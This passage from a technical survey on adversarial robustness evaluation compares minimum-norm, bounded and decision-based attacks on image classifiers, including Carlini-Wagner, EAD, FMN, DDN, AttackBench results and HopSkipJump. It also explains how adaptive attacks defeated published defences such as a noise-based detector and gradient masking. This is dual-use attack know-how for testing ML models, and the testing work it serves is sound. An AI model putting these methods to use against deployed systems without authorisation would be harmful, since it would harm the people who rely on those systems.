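- SLIDE is a bounded attack from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). At each step it changes only the values with the largest gradients.
- FMN-L1 is an unbounded attack that adjusts its radius as it searches.

They did not test EAD or the Carlini-Wagner attack. For the capped runs, they replaced each attack's projection with an exact projection onto all the constraints at once (the l1 limit, the cap and the valid pixel range) and applied it at every step. They counted an attack as successful only if the label changed and a numerical check confirmed that the perturbation met every constraint.

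To see whether clipping a finished perturbation would do just as well, they attacked 4,750 CIFAR-10 images that an ordinary ResNet-18 network classified correctly. The l1 radius was 4 and the cap was 16/255. The success rates were:

| Attack | Clipped afterwards | Cap enforced during the search |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 46.72% | 92.21% |
| FMN-L1 | 3.83% | 91.94% |

The gap was 45 percentage points for APGD-L1 and 88 for FMN-L1. Clipping removes part of the change without letting the attack use the freed budget elsewhere. If the two-pixel example has an l1 radius of 0.28 and each pixel can change by at most 0.2, clipping the smallest l1 perturbation, (0, −0.25), gives (0, −0.20), and the classifier is still correct with a margin of 0.2. A search that accounts for the per-pixel limit also darkens the first pixel by 0.067 and reaches the decision boundary with a total change of 0.267.

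FMN-L1 probably lost more because, as an unbounded attack, it stops just past the decision boundary, where almost any reduction in the perturbation restores the correct label. For the same reason, altering the results of the Carlini-Wagner attack or EAD afterwards is likely to make many of them fail when κ = 0. The 88-point figure doesn't apply directly to these attacks because it comes from one network and from capping individual values instead of reducing the total l1 size.

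In the main experiment, Shirian and colleagues tested six ordinary networks, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The l1 radius was 4 on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet. In all 18 combinations of network and attack, the attack kept at least 95 percent of its uncapped success rate at a cap of 32/255 or lower. At the tightest cap that met this standard, the median attack kept 97 percent of its success rate, while its largest single change fell by 80 percent. The effective number of altered values (the squared ratio of l1 size to l2 size) nearly tripled.

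Shirian and colleagues reran APGD-L1 without a cap, at the l1 size of each successful capped perturbation. The median largest change was 0.306 without the cap and 0.063 with it on CIFAR-10, and 0.457 and 0.016 on ImageNet. The capped perturbations were therefore not less concentrated simply because they were smaller. Attacks on ordinary networks tend to concentrate their changes, but they can usually succeed without doing so.

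Adversarially trained networks gave more varied results. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for l1 robustness, APGD-L1 kept 97 percent of its success rate at a cap of 32/255, though it had succeeded on only 8.65 percent of images without a cap. On two networks trained for l∞ robustness, APGD-L1 lost more than 5 percent of its successes even at the loosest cap. This makes sense because l∞ training protects against small changes to many values, so an l1 attacker has to rely on large ones. But SLIDE lost nothing at a cap of 4/255 on one of these two networks, so the result also depends on the attack. SLIDE's results are harder to interpret because its capped and uncapped runs used different projections.

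### A discarded result does not certify the image

Discarding a perturbation means only that this attack produced no valid counterexample. In the two-pixel example, EAD with β = 0 returns (−0.12, −0.16), which the evaluator discards at an l1 radius of 0.26 because its l1 size is 0.28. Shrinking the perturbation to fit doesn't help, because projecting it onto the l1 ball gives (−0.11, −0.15), where the margin is still 0.07. Yet (0, −0.25) reaches the boundary and is within the allowed ball, with an l1 size of 0.25.

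The difference can be much larger on real networks. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) found that EAD's l1 results were up to six times worse than those of a newer attack. An EAD perturbation at twice the allowed radius is therefore weak evidence that the ball contains no adversarial example.

Bounded attacks miss valid perturbations too. On an ImageNet vision transformer, Shirian and colleagues found that APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.50 percent of images without a cap and on 78.75 percent with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed valid perturbations on at least 15 percent of the images.

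An unbounded attack may also find a valid perturbation and then fail to return it, because its rule for choosing the final image may not use the norm in the claim. Suppose a run in the two-pixel example produced these three successful perturbations:

| Perturbation | l1 size | l2 size | l∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.28 | 0.200 | 0.16 |
| (0, −0.25) | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| (−0.143, −0.143) | 0.286 | 0.202 | 0.143 |

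Each perturbation is the smallest in a different norm. Only (0, −0.25) counts as a success at an l1 radius of 0.26, and only (−0.143, −0.143) counts at an l∞ radius of 0.15. An attack that kept only the perturbation with the smallest l2 norm would fail at both radii.

Evaluators should therefore consider every successful image from the search and choose the one with the smallest perturbation in the norm under test. They don't have to store every image. After each step, the code can check whether the network misclassifies the image, compute the perturbation's size in each norm of interest, and save the image for any norm in which its perturbation is the smallest so far. This takes far less computation than a pass through the network. The code should accept any misclassified image, even if its logit margin is below κ.

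### Measuring size in the right norm

Norm mismatch occurs when an attack minimises one norm and the robustness claim concerns another. On Chen and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini-Wagner perturbations had an average l∞ size of 0.044, above the usual l∞ radius of 0.031. An iterative gradient attack designed for l∞ succeeded with perturbations averaging only 0.018, so the larger Carlini-Wagner figure does not show that the network resists l∞ perturbations. Most of the discarded Carlini-Wagner results would reflect the choice of attack rather than the strength of the network.

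The evaluator must also measure the perturbation's size in the same norm as the radius. For example, EAD's perturbations for this network had an average l∞ size of 0.170, which is below the l2 radius of 0.5, but their average l2 size was 0.613.

Sometimes the size in one norm settles the question for another. For any perturbation of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with an l2 size of at most 0.031 must fit inside the usual l∞ ball, and one with an l2 size above 1.74 can't. A perturbation between these sizes could be inside or outside, so the evaluator has to compute its l∞ size.

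Careful comparisons use each attack for the norm it was designed for. In its MNIST tests, *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* lists EAD among its l1 attacks and the Carlini-Wagner attack among its l2 attacks. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* takes networks trained for l∞ or l2 robustness, tests them in the l1, l2 and l∞ norms, and reports a separate accuracy for each norm. When developers claim that a network is robust in several norms at once, a perturbation counts if it fits inside any one of the balls.

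### Pixel scale and rounding

The size of a perturbation also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Many networks first normalise an image by subtracting a mean from each value and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 0.03 becomes 0.12 after normalisation. An evaluator who compared the normalised change with an l∞ radius of 0.031 would wrongly discard it. Shirian and colleagues avoid this by treating normalisation as part of the network and measuring all perturbations on the original scale from 0 to 1.

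Rounding pixels to the 256 levels of an image file can undo a misclassification and can also increase the perturbation's size. Suppose an attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.6 of a level, giving an l1 size of about 7.2. Rounding turns each change into a full level and raises the l1 size to about 12.05, just over the usual radius of 12. If the threat model requires a real image file, the evaluator should round the image before classifying it again and measuring the perturbation.

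Rounding pixel values to whole levels cannot push a perturbation outside an l∞ ball of radius 8/255. The original values are already whole levels, so a change of at most 8 levels is still at most 8 after rounding.

Rounding errors can also make a perturbation exceed ε in the seventh decimal place, even after the attack has projected it onto the ball. Evaluators can avoid discarding such results by stating a small tolerance.

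### Sharma and Chen's attack outside the l∞ limit

Sharma and Chen (2017) challenged this practice most directly in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*. Mądry and colleagues had trained an MNIST network to resist l∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 and invited others to attack it within that limit. Sharma and Chen argued that the limit was unrealistic and put attacks that minimise other norms at a disadvantage, so they ignored it.

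They computed adversarial examples for 1,000 test images on three undefended networks together, then tested them on the robust network. The untargeted results included the following, with sizes averaged over successful examples:

| Attack | κ | Success rate | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | none | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10 | 4.9% | 23.23 | 1.70 | 0.42 |
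| Carlini-Wagner | 50 | 99.1% | 78.65 | 5.60 | 0.94 |
| EAD | 10 | 39.9% | 19.19 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD | 30 | 94.5% | 34.28 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| EAD | 50 | 99.6% | 57.68 | 5.84 | 1.00 |

The EAD examples had average l∞ sizes far above 0.3, so a test of the original claim would discard nearly all of them. But Sharma and Chen found that the digits still looked much the same. PGD examples with a similar l∞ size were covered in noise, and even PGD at 0.3 added visible noise without fooling the network. Sharma and Chen conclude that l∞ should not be the only measure of visual distortion.

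The l∞ norm is a poor guide to visibility. Turning one black pixel white gives the largest possible l∞ size, 1, but leaves the digit easy to read. A perturbation outside the allowed ball may therefore expose a real error that a person would not make, even though it doesn't contradict the claim that the model is robust inside the ball.

However, the evidence on visibility is limited. Sharma and Chen judged a few example images themselves and did not test whether other people would still recognise the digits. Their main untargeted comparison also used EAD at κ = 10, where only 39.9 percent of attacks succeeded.

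At κ = 50, nearly all attacks succeeded, but the perturbations had an average l2 size of 5.84. If l2 balls of that radius were drawn around every MNIST digit, at least half of them would overlap the ball around an image with a different label. No network could therefore be robust to every l2 perturbation of that size, although this doesn't show that EAD changed the true class of any digit.

Enlarging the l∞ ball to include EAD's examples would not work either. An l∞ ball of radius 1 contains every valid image. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network at larger radii, its accuracy on clean images fell from 98.16 percent at 0.3 to 11.35 percent at 0.4, about the level of guessing.

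Carlini and colleagues cite Sharma and Chen's paper as an example of useful work that deliberately goes outside a defence's threat model. The paper shows that robustness to l∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 offers little protection against larger changes to fewer pixels. This does not refute Mądry and colleagues' claim, which never covered such changes. Developers who want protection against these changes need to make a separate claim, for example with an l1 radius, and test it with attacks suited to that norm.

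Sharma and Chen suggest using l1 or l2 alongside l∞, but l1 size doesn't determine visibility either. When Shirian and colleagues capped APGD-L1 at 4/255 on an ImageNet network without changing the l1 radius, two learned measures of visual difference fell by 68 and 62 percent. They caution that these measures don't establish what people can see.

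## How often do these attacks miss perturbations that exist?

Nobody can count every miss, because nobody knows the true smallest distances. But if the Carlini-Wagner attack reports a distance of 1.8 for an image and another attack finds an adversarial example at 1.3, the Carlini-Wagner attack missed a smaller perturbation. Such comparisons give a minimum miss rate, which rises as the other attacks improve. For the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack, this rate is low on most networks but very high on a few defended ones. EAD misses more often in l1 than the Carlini-Wagner attack does in l2.

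### Misses at a fixed radius

Rony and colleagues ran three unbounded l2 attacks on the same networks: the Carlini-Wagner attack with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each, DeepFool, and their own attack, DDN, with 1,000 steps. They also recorded the smallest perturbation that any of the three found for each image. The robust accuracies, at radius 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, were:

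| Network | C&W | DDN | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 42.1% | 45.2% | 40.8% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 73.0% | 69.9% | 67.3% |
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 88.0% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 57.1% | 56.9% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with DDN | 67.9% | 68.0% | 67.6% |

The gap between the C&W column and the last column is the share of images on which the Carlini-Wagner attack missed a valid perturbation. It ranges from 0.3 to 5.7 percentage points. DDN also missed valid perturbations, including on 4.4 percent of the images for the undefended MNIST network.

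A later attack showed that the true figure for one of these networks is much higher. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) reports that a new attack, FMN, reached a median l2 distance of 1.23 on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. At least half of the images therefore have an adversarial example within 1.23, so robust accuracy at radius 1.5 can't be above 50 percent, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack had left it at 73 percent. The two experiments may have used different test images, but that could hardly explain a gap of 23 points.

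### Steps, step size and the choice of c

Some misses happen because the search is too short. A common setting, which Chen and colleagues used for both attacks, is nine values of c with 1,000 steps each. Each step takes two passes through the network, so attacking one image takes 18,000 passes, or 162,000 if each of the nine wrong CIFAR-10 labels is tried as a target. At the speeds Rony and colleagues measured on one graphics card, 9,000 steps on 1,000 images would take about 7.5 minutes for a small CIFAR-10 network and 15 hours for Inception v3. In their tests, stopping a run when it no longer made progress reduced the nominal 90,000 steps to about 54,000 on MNIST and 21,000 on ImageNet.

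Cutting the search much further makes the attack unreliable. Rony and colleagues gave the Carlini-Wagner attack only 100 steps per image and tuned its settings for the shorter run. Against the hardest target on MNIST, it succeeded on 69.9 percent of images with four values of c and 25 steps each, and on 31.7 percent with one value of c and 100 steps. The full search succeeded on every image, and none of the runs limited the perturbation's size, so the shorter runs missed perturbations that exist.

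The step size limits how far the attack can get, because with the tanh substitution Adam changes each variable w by at most roughly the step size per step. At a step size of 0.01, 25 steps can move a pixel from 0.5 by only about 0.12. In the two-pixel example the second pixel has to move by 0.16, so the run would end before reaching the decision boundary. A step size that is too large makes the attack jump back and forth across the boundary. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel and colleagues found that changing the best step size by a factor of ten made the Carlini-Wagner attack's results almost 50 percent worse, and larger changes disabled it completely.

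The search for c can fail too. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best c ranged from about 0.0005 to 32, and adversarially trained networks often needed the higher values. A search that starts at 0.001 and multiplies by ten first exceeds 32 on its sixth try, which leaves three of nine tries to refine the value. If the evaluator allows only four tries, the search ends at c = 1 and may find no adversarial example.

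The right c also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing both logits in the two-pixel example by ten million would raise the lowest successful c from 0.08 to 800,000. Carlini's code would stop at 100,000 on its ninth try and report a failure, although the boundary would still be only 0.2 away. An evaluator can detect this problem from the success rate, which should be 100 percent when perturbation size is unlimited.

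Even a long, well-tuned run can end in a local minimum. The effects of step size, run length and restarts are clearest in a case involving PGD. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined a CIFAR-10 defence that combines several diverse networks. Its developers had run PGD for ten steps and measured a robust accuracy of 48 percent at an l∞ radius of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26 percent, using 250 steps reduced it to 10 percent, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7 percent. Brendel and colleagues' attack then found adversarial examples for the remaining images.

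### A search that starts on the wrong side of the boundary

Brendel and colleagues reversed the usual direction of the search by starting from an image that the network already misclassifies, which may be far from the original. Their attack first searches for the decision boundary along the straight line between the two images, then follows the boundary towards the original image. At each step it treats the boundary as locally flat and computes the best move within a small region, while keeping the pixel values valid. The gradient is usually more informative near the boundary than at the original image, where it may be close to zero.

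They compared this attack with the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD on 1,000 images per network. Each attack ran five times per setting, with up to 96 settings for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and they kept the best result for each image. For EAD they set β to 0.01. The table gives median l2 distances for untargeted attacks, and the ratio of EAD's median l1 distance to that of the new attack:

| Network | C&W, l2 | New attack, l2 | EAD ratio, untargeted | EAD ratio, targeted |
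|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 3.24 | 1.15 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| MNIST, certified defence | 2.78 | 1.62 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.72 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The paper's summary that EAD is up to six times worse falls between the largest untargeted ratio and the largest targeted one.

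The Carlini-Wagner attack came close to the new attack on three of these networks and did badly on the other two. It also came close on an undefended ImageNet network (0.14 against 0.13). EAD did worse than the new attack on almost all the networks, which matters at some radii. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the published l1 figures appear to be averages over the 3,072 input values. Converted to sums, they are about 8.8 for EAD and 3.6 for the new attack. At an l1 radius of 6, EAD alone would find no adversarial example for more than half of the images, although more than half have one within 3.6. At the usual radius of 12, the difference would be smaller.

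### How the newer attacks search

Several newer attacks avoid repeating the whole run for each value of c.

DDN (decoupled direction and norm) removes c. It fixes the length of the perturbation at each step and uses the gradient only to change its direction. After a step along the gradient of the cross-entropy, it rescales the perturbation to the current radius. If the network misclassifies the result, the radius shrinks by 5 percent, and otherwise it grows by 5 percent. In the two-pixel example, a radius that starts at 1 takes about 32 steps to shrink to 0.2 and then moves back and forth across the boundary. An increase followed by a decrease lowers the radius by 0.25 percent, which slowly refines the search. On ImageNet, Rony and colleagues found an average distance of 0.38 with 100 steps of DDN, compared with 0.47 for the full Carlini-Wagner search. DDN took less than 10 minutes for 1,000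 images, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours, but DDN failed on 0.4 percent of the images with 100 steps.

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to the l0, l1 and l∞ norms. It shortens a perturbation that exceeds the radius but, unlike DDN, doesn't stretch one already inside it. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant stretching hinders the search in other norms, especially those that favour few changes. FMN also uses the difference in logits instead of cross-entropy, and estimates its first radius by dividing the margin by the dual norm of the gradient, which gives exactly 0.2 in the two-pixel example. It then changes the radius by smaller and smaller amounts so that the search settles.

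With about 1,000 queries per run, FMN's median l2 distance on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 0.61, compared with 0.67 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with DDN, both attacks had a median of 0.91. The large difference was again on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, where the median was 1.23 for FMN and 4.22 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On that network, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 799 queries to come within 10 percent of its final result, while FMN needed 94.

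ALMA, which Rony and three co-authors introduced in 2021, also uses a weight like c, but adjusts it during a single run. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool for constrained optimisation. The objective is the perturbation's size plus a weighted measure of how far the image is from being misclassified, plus a penalty that grows faster as this shortfall increases. The attack raises the weight while the network still classifies the image correctly and lowers it after a misclassification. In the two-pixel example, the weight that balances squared l2 size against the margin at the boundary is 0.08, which the Carlini-Wagner attack approaches over nine runs.

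Matyasko and Chau introduced PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) in 2021. It also treats the weight as a second unknown and alternates between two updates. The primal step changes the perturbation to lower the weighted objective, and the dual step changes the weight according to whether the image is still correctly classified. After each gradient step, the attack applies the proximal operation for the norm, which for l1 is the same soft-thresholding that EAD uses. PDPGD in the l1 norm is therefore close to EAD, but it doesn't need a separate run for every c.

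Auto-PGD needed a different change to work well in the l1 norm. Small l1 perturbations push a few pixels all the way to 0 or 1, so projecting onto the norm ball and then clipping to the valid pixel range leaves more of the budget unused than in l2, where the change is spread over more pixels. The l1 version, l1-APGD, therefore uses the method from *Mind the box* to project exactly onto both constraints at once.

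### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in AttackBench, using the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images. All attacks were untargeted and had at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image, which allows about 1,000 steps. If the Carlini-Wagner attack tries nine values of c, it has about 111 steps for each. The limit therefore puts the attack at a disadvantage compared with its default settings, but the results show what it achieves with the amount of compute evaluators usually have.

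To score an attack, AttackBench compares its distances with the smallest ones that any tested attack found. Cinà and colleagues define the score, called optimality, through the areas under two robustness curves. This is the same as

optimality = Σ(ε₀ − d̂ᵢ) / Σ(ε₀ − dᵢ)

where the sums run over the correctly classified images, d̂ᵢ is the attack's distance for image i, dᵢ is the smallest distance from any attack, and ε₀ is the largest of these smallest distances. A distance d̂ᵢ above ε₀, or a failure, counts as ε₀. An attack scores 100 percent if it always finds the smallest known perturbation and 0 if it finds nothing useful.

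In the earlier example, five images have distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. An attack might report 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 for them. The index leaves out the first image because the network misclassifies it from the start. The numerator is 0.85 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.65, the denominator is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 = 2, and the score is 82.5 percent. This attack misses no images at radius 0.5 and one in five at radius 0.8. Readers can't convert the index into a miss rate at a single radius because it measures performance over the whole range of radii.

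The following CIFAR-10 scores are for two attacks that minimise l2, C&W and DDN, and two that minimise l1, EAD and PDPGD. The PDPGD implementation is from AdvLib, and the other three are from the Foolbox library. AttackBench ranked 42 implementations in l2 and 21 in l1.

| Network | C&W (rank) | DDN | EAD (rank) | PDPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8 (17th) | 98.0 | 82 (12th) | 96 |
| Certified defence | 58.3 (25th) | 88.7 | 61 (12th) | 91 |
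| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 77.0 (26th) | 97.9 | 48 (18th) | 93 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67.3 (21st) | 83.2 | 83 (9th) | 90 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 94.4 (16th) | 96.6 | 86 (11th) | 97 |
| Average | 78.6 | 92.9 | 72 | 93 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack nearly matched DDN on the undefended network and on the one with ordinary adversarial training, but fell far behind on the other three. EAD trailed PDPGD everywhere. It may have stopped too early, since it used far fewer passes than the limit allowed, about 610 on the undefended network. Its rule for choosing the final image can't be the reason, because AttackBench keeps the closest misclassified image from every run. EAD did better on ImageNet, reaching 90.7 percent compared with 98 percent for the best l1 attack.

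The attack's score also depends on the library. On the undefended network, the AdvLib version of the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack scored 96.0, the version in IBM's ART library 84.8 and the TorchAttacks version 65.3. The TorchAttacks version stopped after about 200 steps. ART's version computes the gradients of two logits separately instead of the gradient of their difference, so it needs two backward passes per step and takes fewer steps within the same limit.

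The gap between libraries was even larger on the k-winners-take-all network, which misclassified 34.5 percent of the images without any attack. With no limit on perturbation size, the Foolbox version of the Carlini-Wagner attack raised the error rate to 99.3 percent, while the ART version raised it to only 36.9 percent. An evaluator who used ART's version with these settings might have concluded that the network was almost impossible to fool.

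Some of AttackBench's published scores don't fit its own definition of the score. On the undefended network, the TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it couldn't search for a perturbation. It should have scored 0, but it is listed with an l2 score of 66.2. Scores for implementations with low success rates are therefore doubtful. The attacks in the table above succeeded on at least 99 percent of images, so this problem should hardly affect their scores.

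### Gradient masking

The k-winners-take-all network is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept, which makes the logits jump. The gradient describes only the small region before the next jump, so following it may not lead to the decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner loss overcame defensive distillation because the distilled network's logits still changed smoothly, but it can't remove jumps in the logits.

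Tramèr and colleagues broke this defence by smoothing the gradient. At each step, they estimated an average slope from how the loss responded to 20,000 small random changes to the image. With 100 steps of PGD along this slope, they reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0 to 0.16 percent. AttackBench includes no such attack, so its smallest known distances for the k-winners-take-all network are probably too large, and even an attack that scores high on AttackBench may miss many perturbations.

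Gradient masking is also likely if a network seems robust at a radius large enough for the attacker to turn every image grey, or if an attack that uses only the predicted labels succeeds more often than one that uses gradients.

### Changing the attack to fit the defence

A standard attack can also fail because it targets the wrong function. Many defences process the image before classification, add a detector or change how the network turns its outputs into a label. If the evaluator attacks the classifier alone, the rest of the defence may undo the perturbation. An adaptive attack includes those parts in the search.

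One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke compresses each image before classifying it. It uses the discrete cosine transform to describe the image as a sum of wave patterns, then keeps only the strongest ones. This is meant to remove large changes to a few pixels. Its developers had not tested an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues wrote the compression as a differentiable function and joined it to the classifier, so that the gradient measured how each pixel affected the label after compression. They then ran the existing Carlini-Wagner l0 attack on the combination. It succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network, so the defence had added no protection.

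Another defence required a different loss. It trains a network to map each input close to a fixed point for its class, and predicts the class whose point is nearest. The usual cross-entropy loss suits this network badly, so Tramèr and colleagues optimised the distance to the class points directly and reduced accuracy to less than 0.5 percent at an l∞ radius of 0.031. An evaluator could make the same change in the Carlini-Wagner attack or EAD by replacing the logits in the loss with negative squared distances to the points.

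A detector can catch the smallest perturbation that changes a label. With κ = 0, Carlini-Wagner examples lie so close to the decision boundary that slight random noise often changes the label back. One of the thirteen defences adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change unusually. To evade this test, Tramèr and colleagues searched within an l∞ radius of 8/255 for images whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This reduced accuracy to 17 percent, and averaging over the random noise during the search reduced it to zero.

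Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the same defences, and it succeeded only partially on two of them, while the adaptive attacks succeeded completely on both.

### When to use a newer attack

For l2 distances, DDN or FMN should now replace the Carlini-Wagner attack as the first choice. They usually find perturbations that are as small or smaller, with a fraction of the computation, and have no constant c to tune. The Carlini-Wagner attack is still useful for comparing with older results and for producing high-confidence examples that transfer to other networks. It is also a reasonable second attack, since it found some perturbations that DDN missed on the undefended MNIST network.

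EAD is harder to justify as the main l1 attack. l1-APGD is a better choice for testing at a single radius, and PDPGD or FMN is better for measuring distances. EAD can still serve as a quick check, since it took less than a quarter of PDPGD's time on ImageNet. It may also help when another attack performs poorly against a particular defence. On the k-winners-take-all network, EAD scored 83 in the l1 norm, while ALMA scored 17 and the original version of FAB scored 10.

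EAD is a poor substitute for an l0 attack, although minimising l1 tends to concentrate the changes. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) compared EAD with a new attack that minimises a smooth approximation of the l0 norm. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against l∞ perturbations, EAD changed a median of 90 values and the new attack changed 11. On a network trained against l1 perturbations, the medians were 800 and 32. EAD also used more than twice as many queries.

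The newer attacks also need tuning. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) used an automatic search to choose FMN's loss, optimiser and step size separately for each of 12 robust networks. They tuned the attack on one set of images and tested it on another. The tuned version found smaller l∞ perturbations than the default and gave a lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD on 10 of the 12 networks. Tuning one combination of loss and optimiser took about 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single attack on the same batch of 128 images.

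In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) split the Carlini-Wagner attack and seven others into parts, such as the loss, the optimiser and the tanh substitution, and recombined them into 576 attacks. Across seven datasets, the ranking of these attacks depended strongly on the data, the threat model and whether the network had adversarial training. An attack's success on one network is therefore limited evidence that it will find the smallest perturbations on another.

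## What do decision-based attacks add?

The Carlini-Wagner attack, EAD and the newer attacks that outperform them rely on gradients, so gradient masking can make any of them fail. A decision-based attack (also called a label-only or hard-label attack) uses only the label that the network outputs for each image. It needs many passes through the network, but a defence that only masks gradients doesn't stop it. Evaluators with full access to a network therefore run decision-based attacks mainly as a check on their gradient attacks.

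*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the search has to stay close to the decision boundary because the label changes only there. Most decision-based attacks reach the boundary by starting from a misclassified image far away and working back towards the original.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack on networks for large natural images. It works as follows:

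1. Start from a misclassified image. An untargeted attack draws random noise until the network gives it a wrong label. A targeted attack uses any image that the network assigns to the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original the same.
3. If the network still misclassifies the image, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the network misclassifies it too, and otherwise return to the previous one.
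5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack can make almost no further progress.

Suppose that in the two-pixel example the attack has reached the perturbation (0, −0.25), just across the boundary. It uses only the network's labels, not the margins, to accept or reject each step. A sideways step to (0.05, −0.245) makes the margin 0.17, so the network is correct again and the attack rejects the step. A step the other way, to (−0.05, −0.245), makes the margin −0.13. Moving 10 percent closer to the original then gives (−0.045, −0.2205), where the margin is −0.02 and the network is still wrong. The attack keeps this image, and the distance has fallen from 0.25 to 0.225.

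The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should end on the misclassified side. The attack shortens the sideways step when far fewer do and lengthens it when half or more do. It adjusts the step towards the original in a similar way, and the attack has converged when that step shrinks to almost zero.

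In untargeted tests, the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack with default settings on four of five undefended networks. The median l2 distances, converted from the published mean squared errors, were 0.13 for the Boundary Attack and 0.15 for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, and 0.12 and 0.18 for an ImageNet ResNet-50. The Carlini-Wagner attack found smaller perturbations on MNIST (1.31 against 1.68) and in all three targeted tests. The Boundary Attack also needed far more computation, using about 1.2 million forward passes per image on ResNet-50, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

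### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack throws away every rejected step, although a rejection also shows where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer to estimate the direction in which the margin falls fastest. Each round of their attack has three parts:

1. Search along the straight line between the current misclassified image and the original, halving the interval each time, until the image is just across the boundary.
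2. Add many small random changes to this image and record the labels. Average the changes, counting those that lead to a correct label with a minus sign. The average points roughly away from the correctly classified region.
3. Take a step in this direction, halving its length until the network misclassifies the result. The next round begins with another binary search.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the attack starts at (0, −0.4). The binary search tests (0, −0.2), which the network classifies correctly, then (0, −0.3), which it misclassifies, and closes in on (0, −0.25). From there, the attack tests brightening and darkening each pixel slightly, one at a time. Brightening either pixel gives the correct label, and darkening either gives the wrong one. The signed average of these changes points along (−0.71, −0.71), only 8 degrees from the best direction, (−0.6, −0.8).

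In the first round, the step is as long as the current distance, 0.25, and reaches (−0.177, −0.427). The next binary search returns to the boundary at (−0.079, −0.191), a distance of 0.206, so one round has removed most of the excess over the true distance of 0.2. In later rounds, the attack takes shorter steps relative to the current distance and tests more random changes, starting with 100 and increasing in proportion to the square root of the round number. The l∞ version uses only the sign of each entry in the estimated direction.

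Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested both attacks on undefended networks with a fixed number of queries, each of which is one forward pass. The median l2 distances for their ResNets were:

| Test | Boundary Attack, 1,000 queries | Boundary Attack, 20,000 | HopSkipJump, 1,000 | HopSkipJump, 5,000 | HopSkipJump, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 2.78 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
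| CIFAR-10, targeted | 7.83 | 0.59 | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 36.86 | 2.71 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 87.49 | 40.92 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump was much more efficient, especially with few queries. On ImageNet, however, it was still making progress when the experiment ended at 25,000 queries.

### The effect of stopping early

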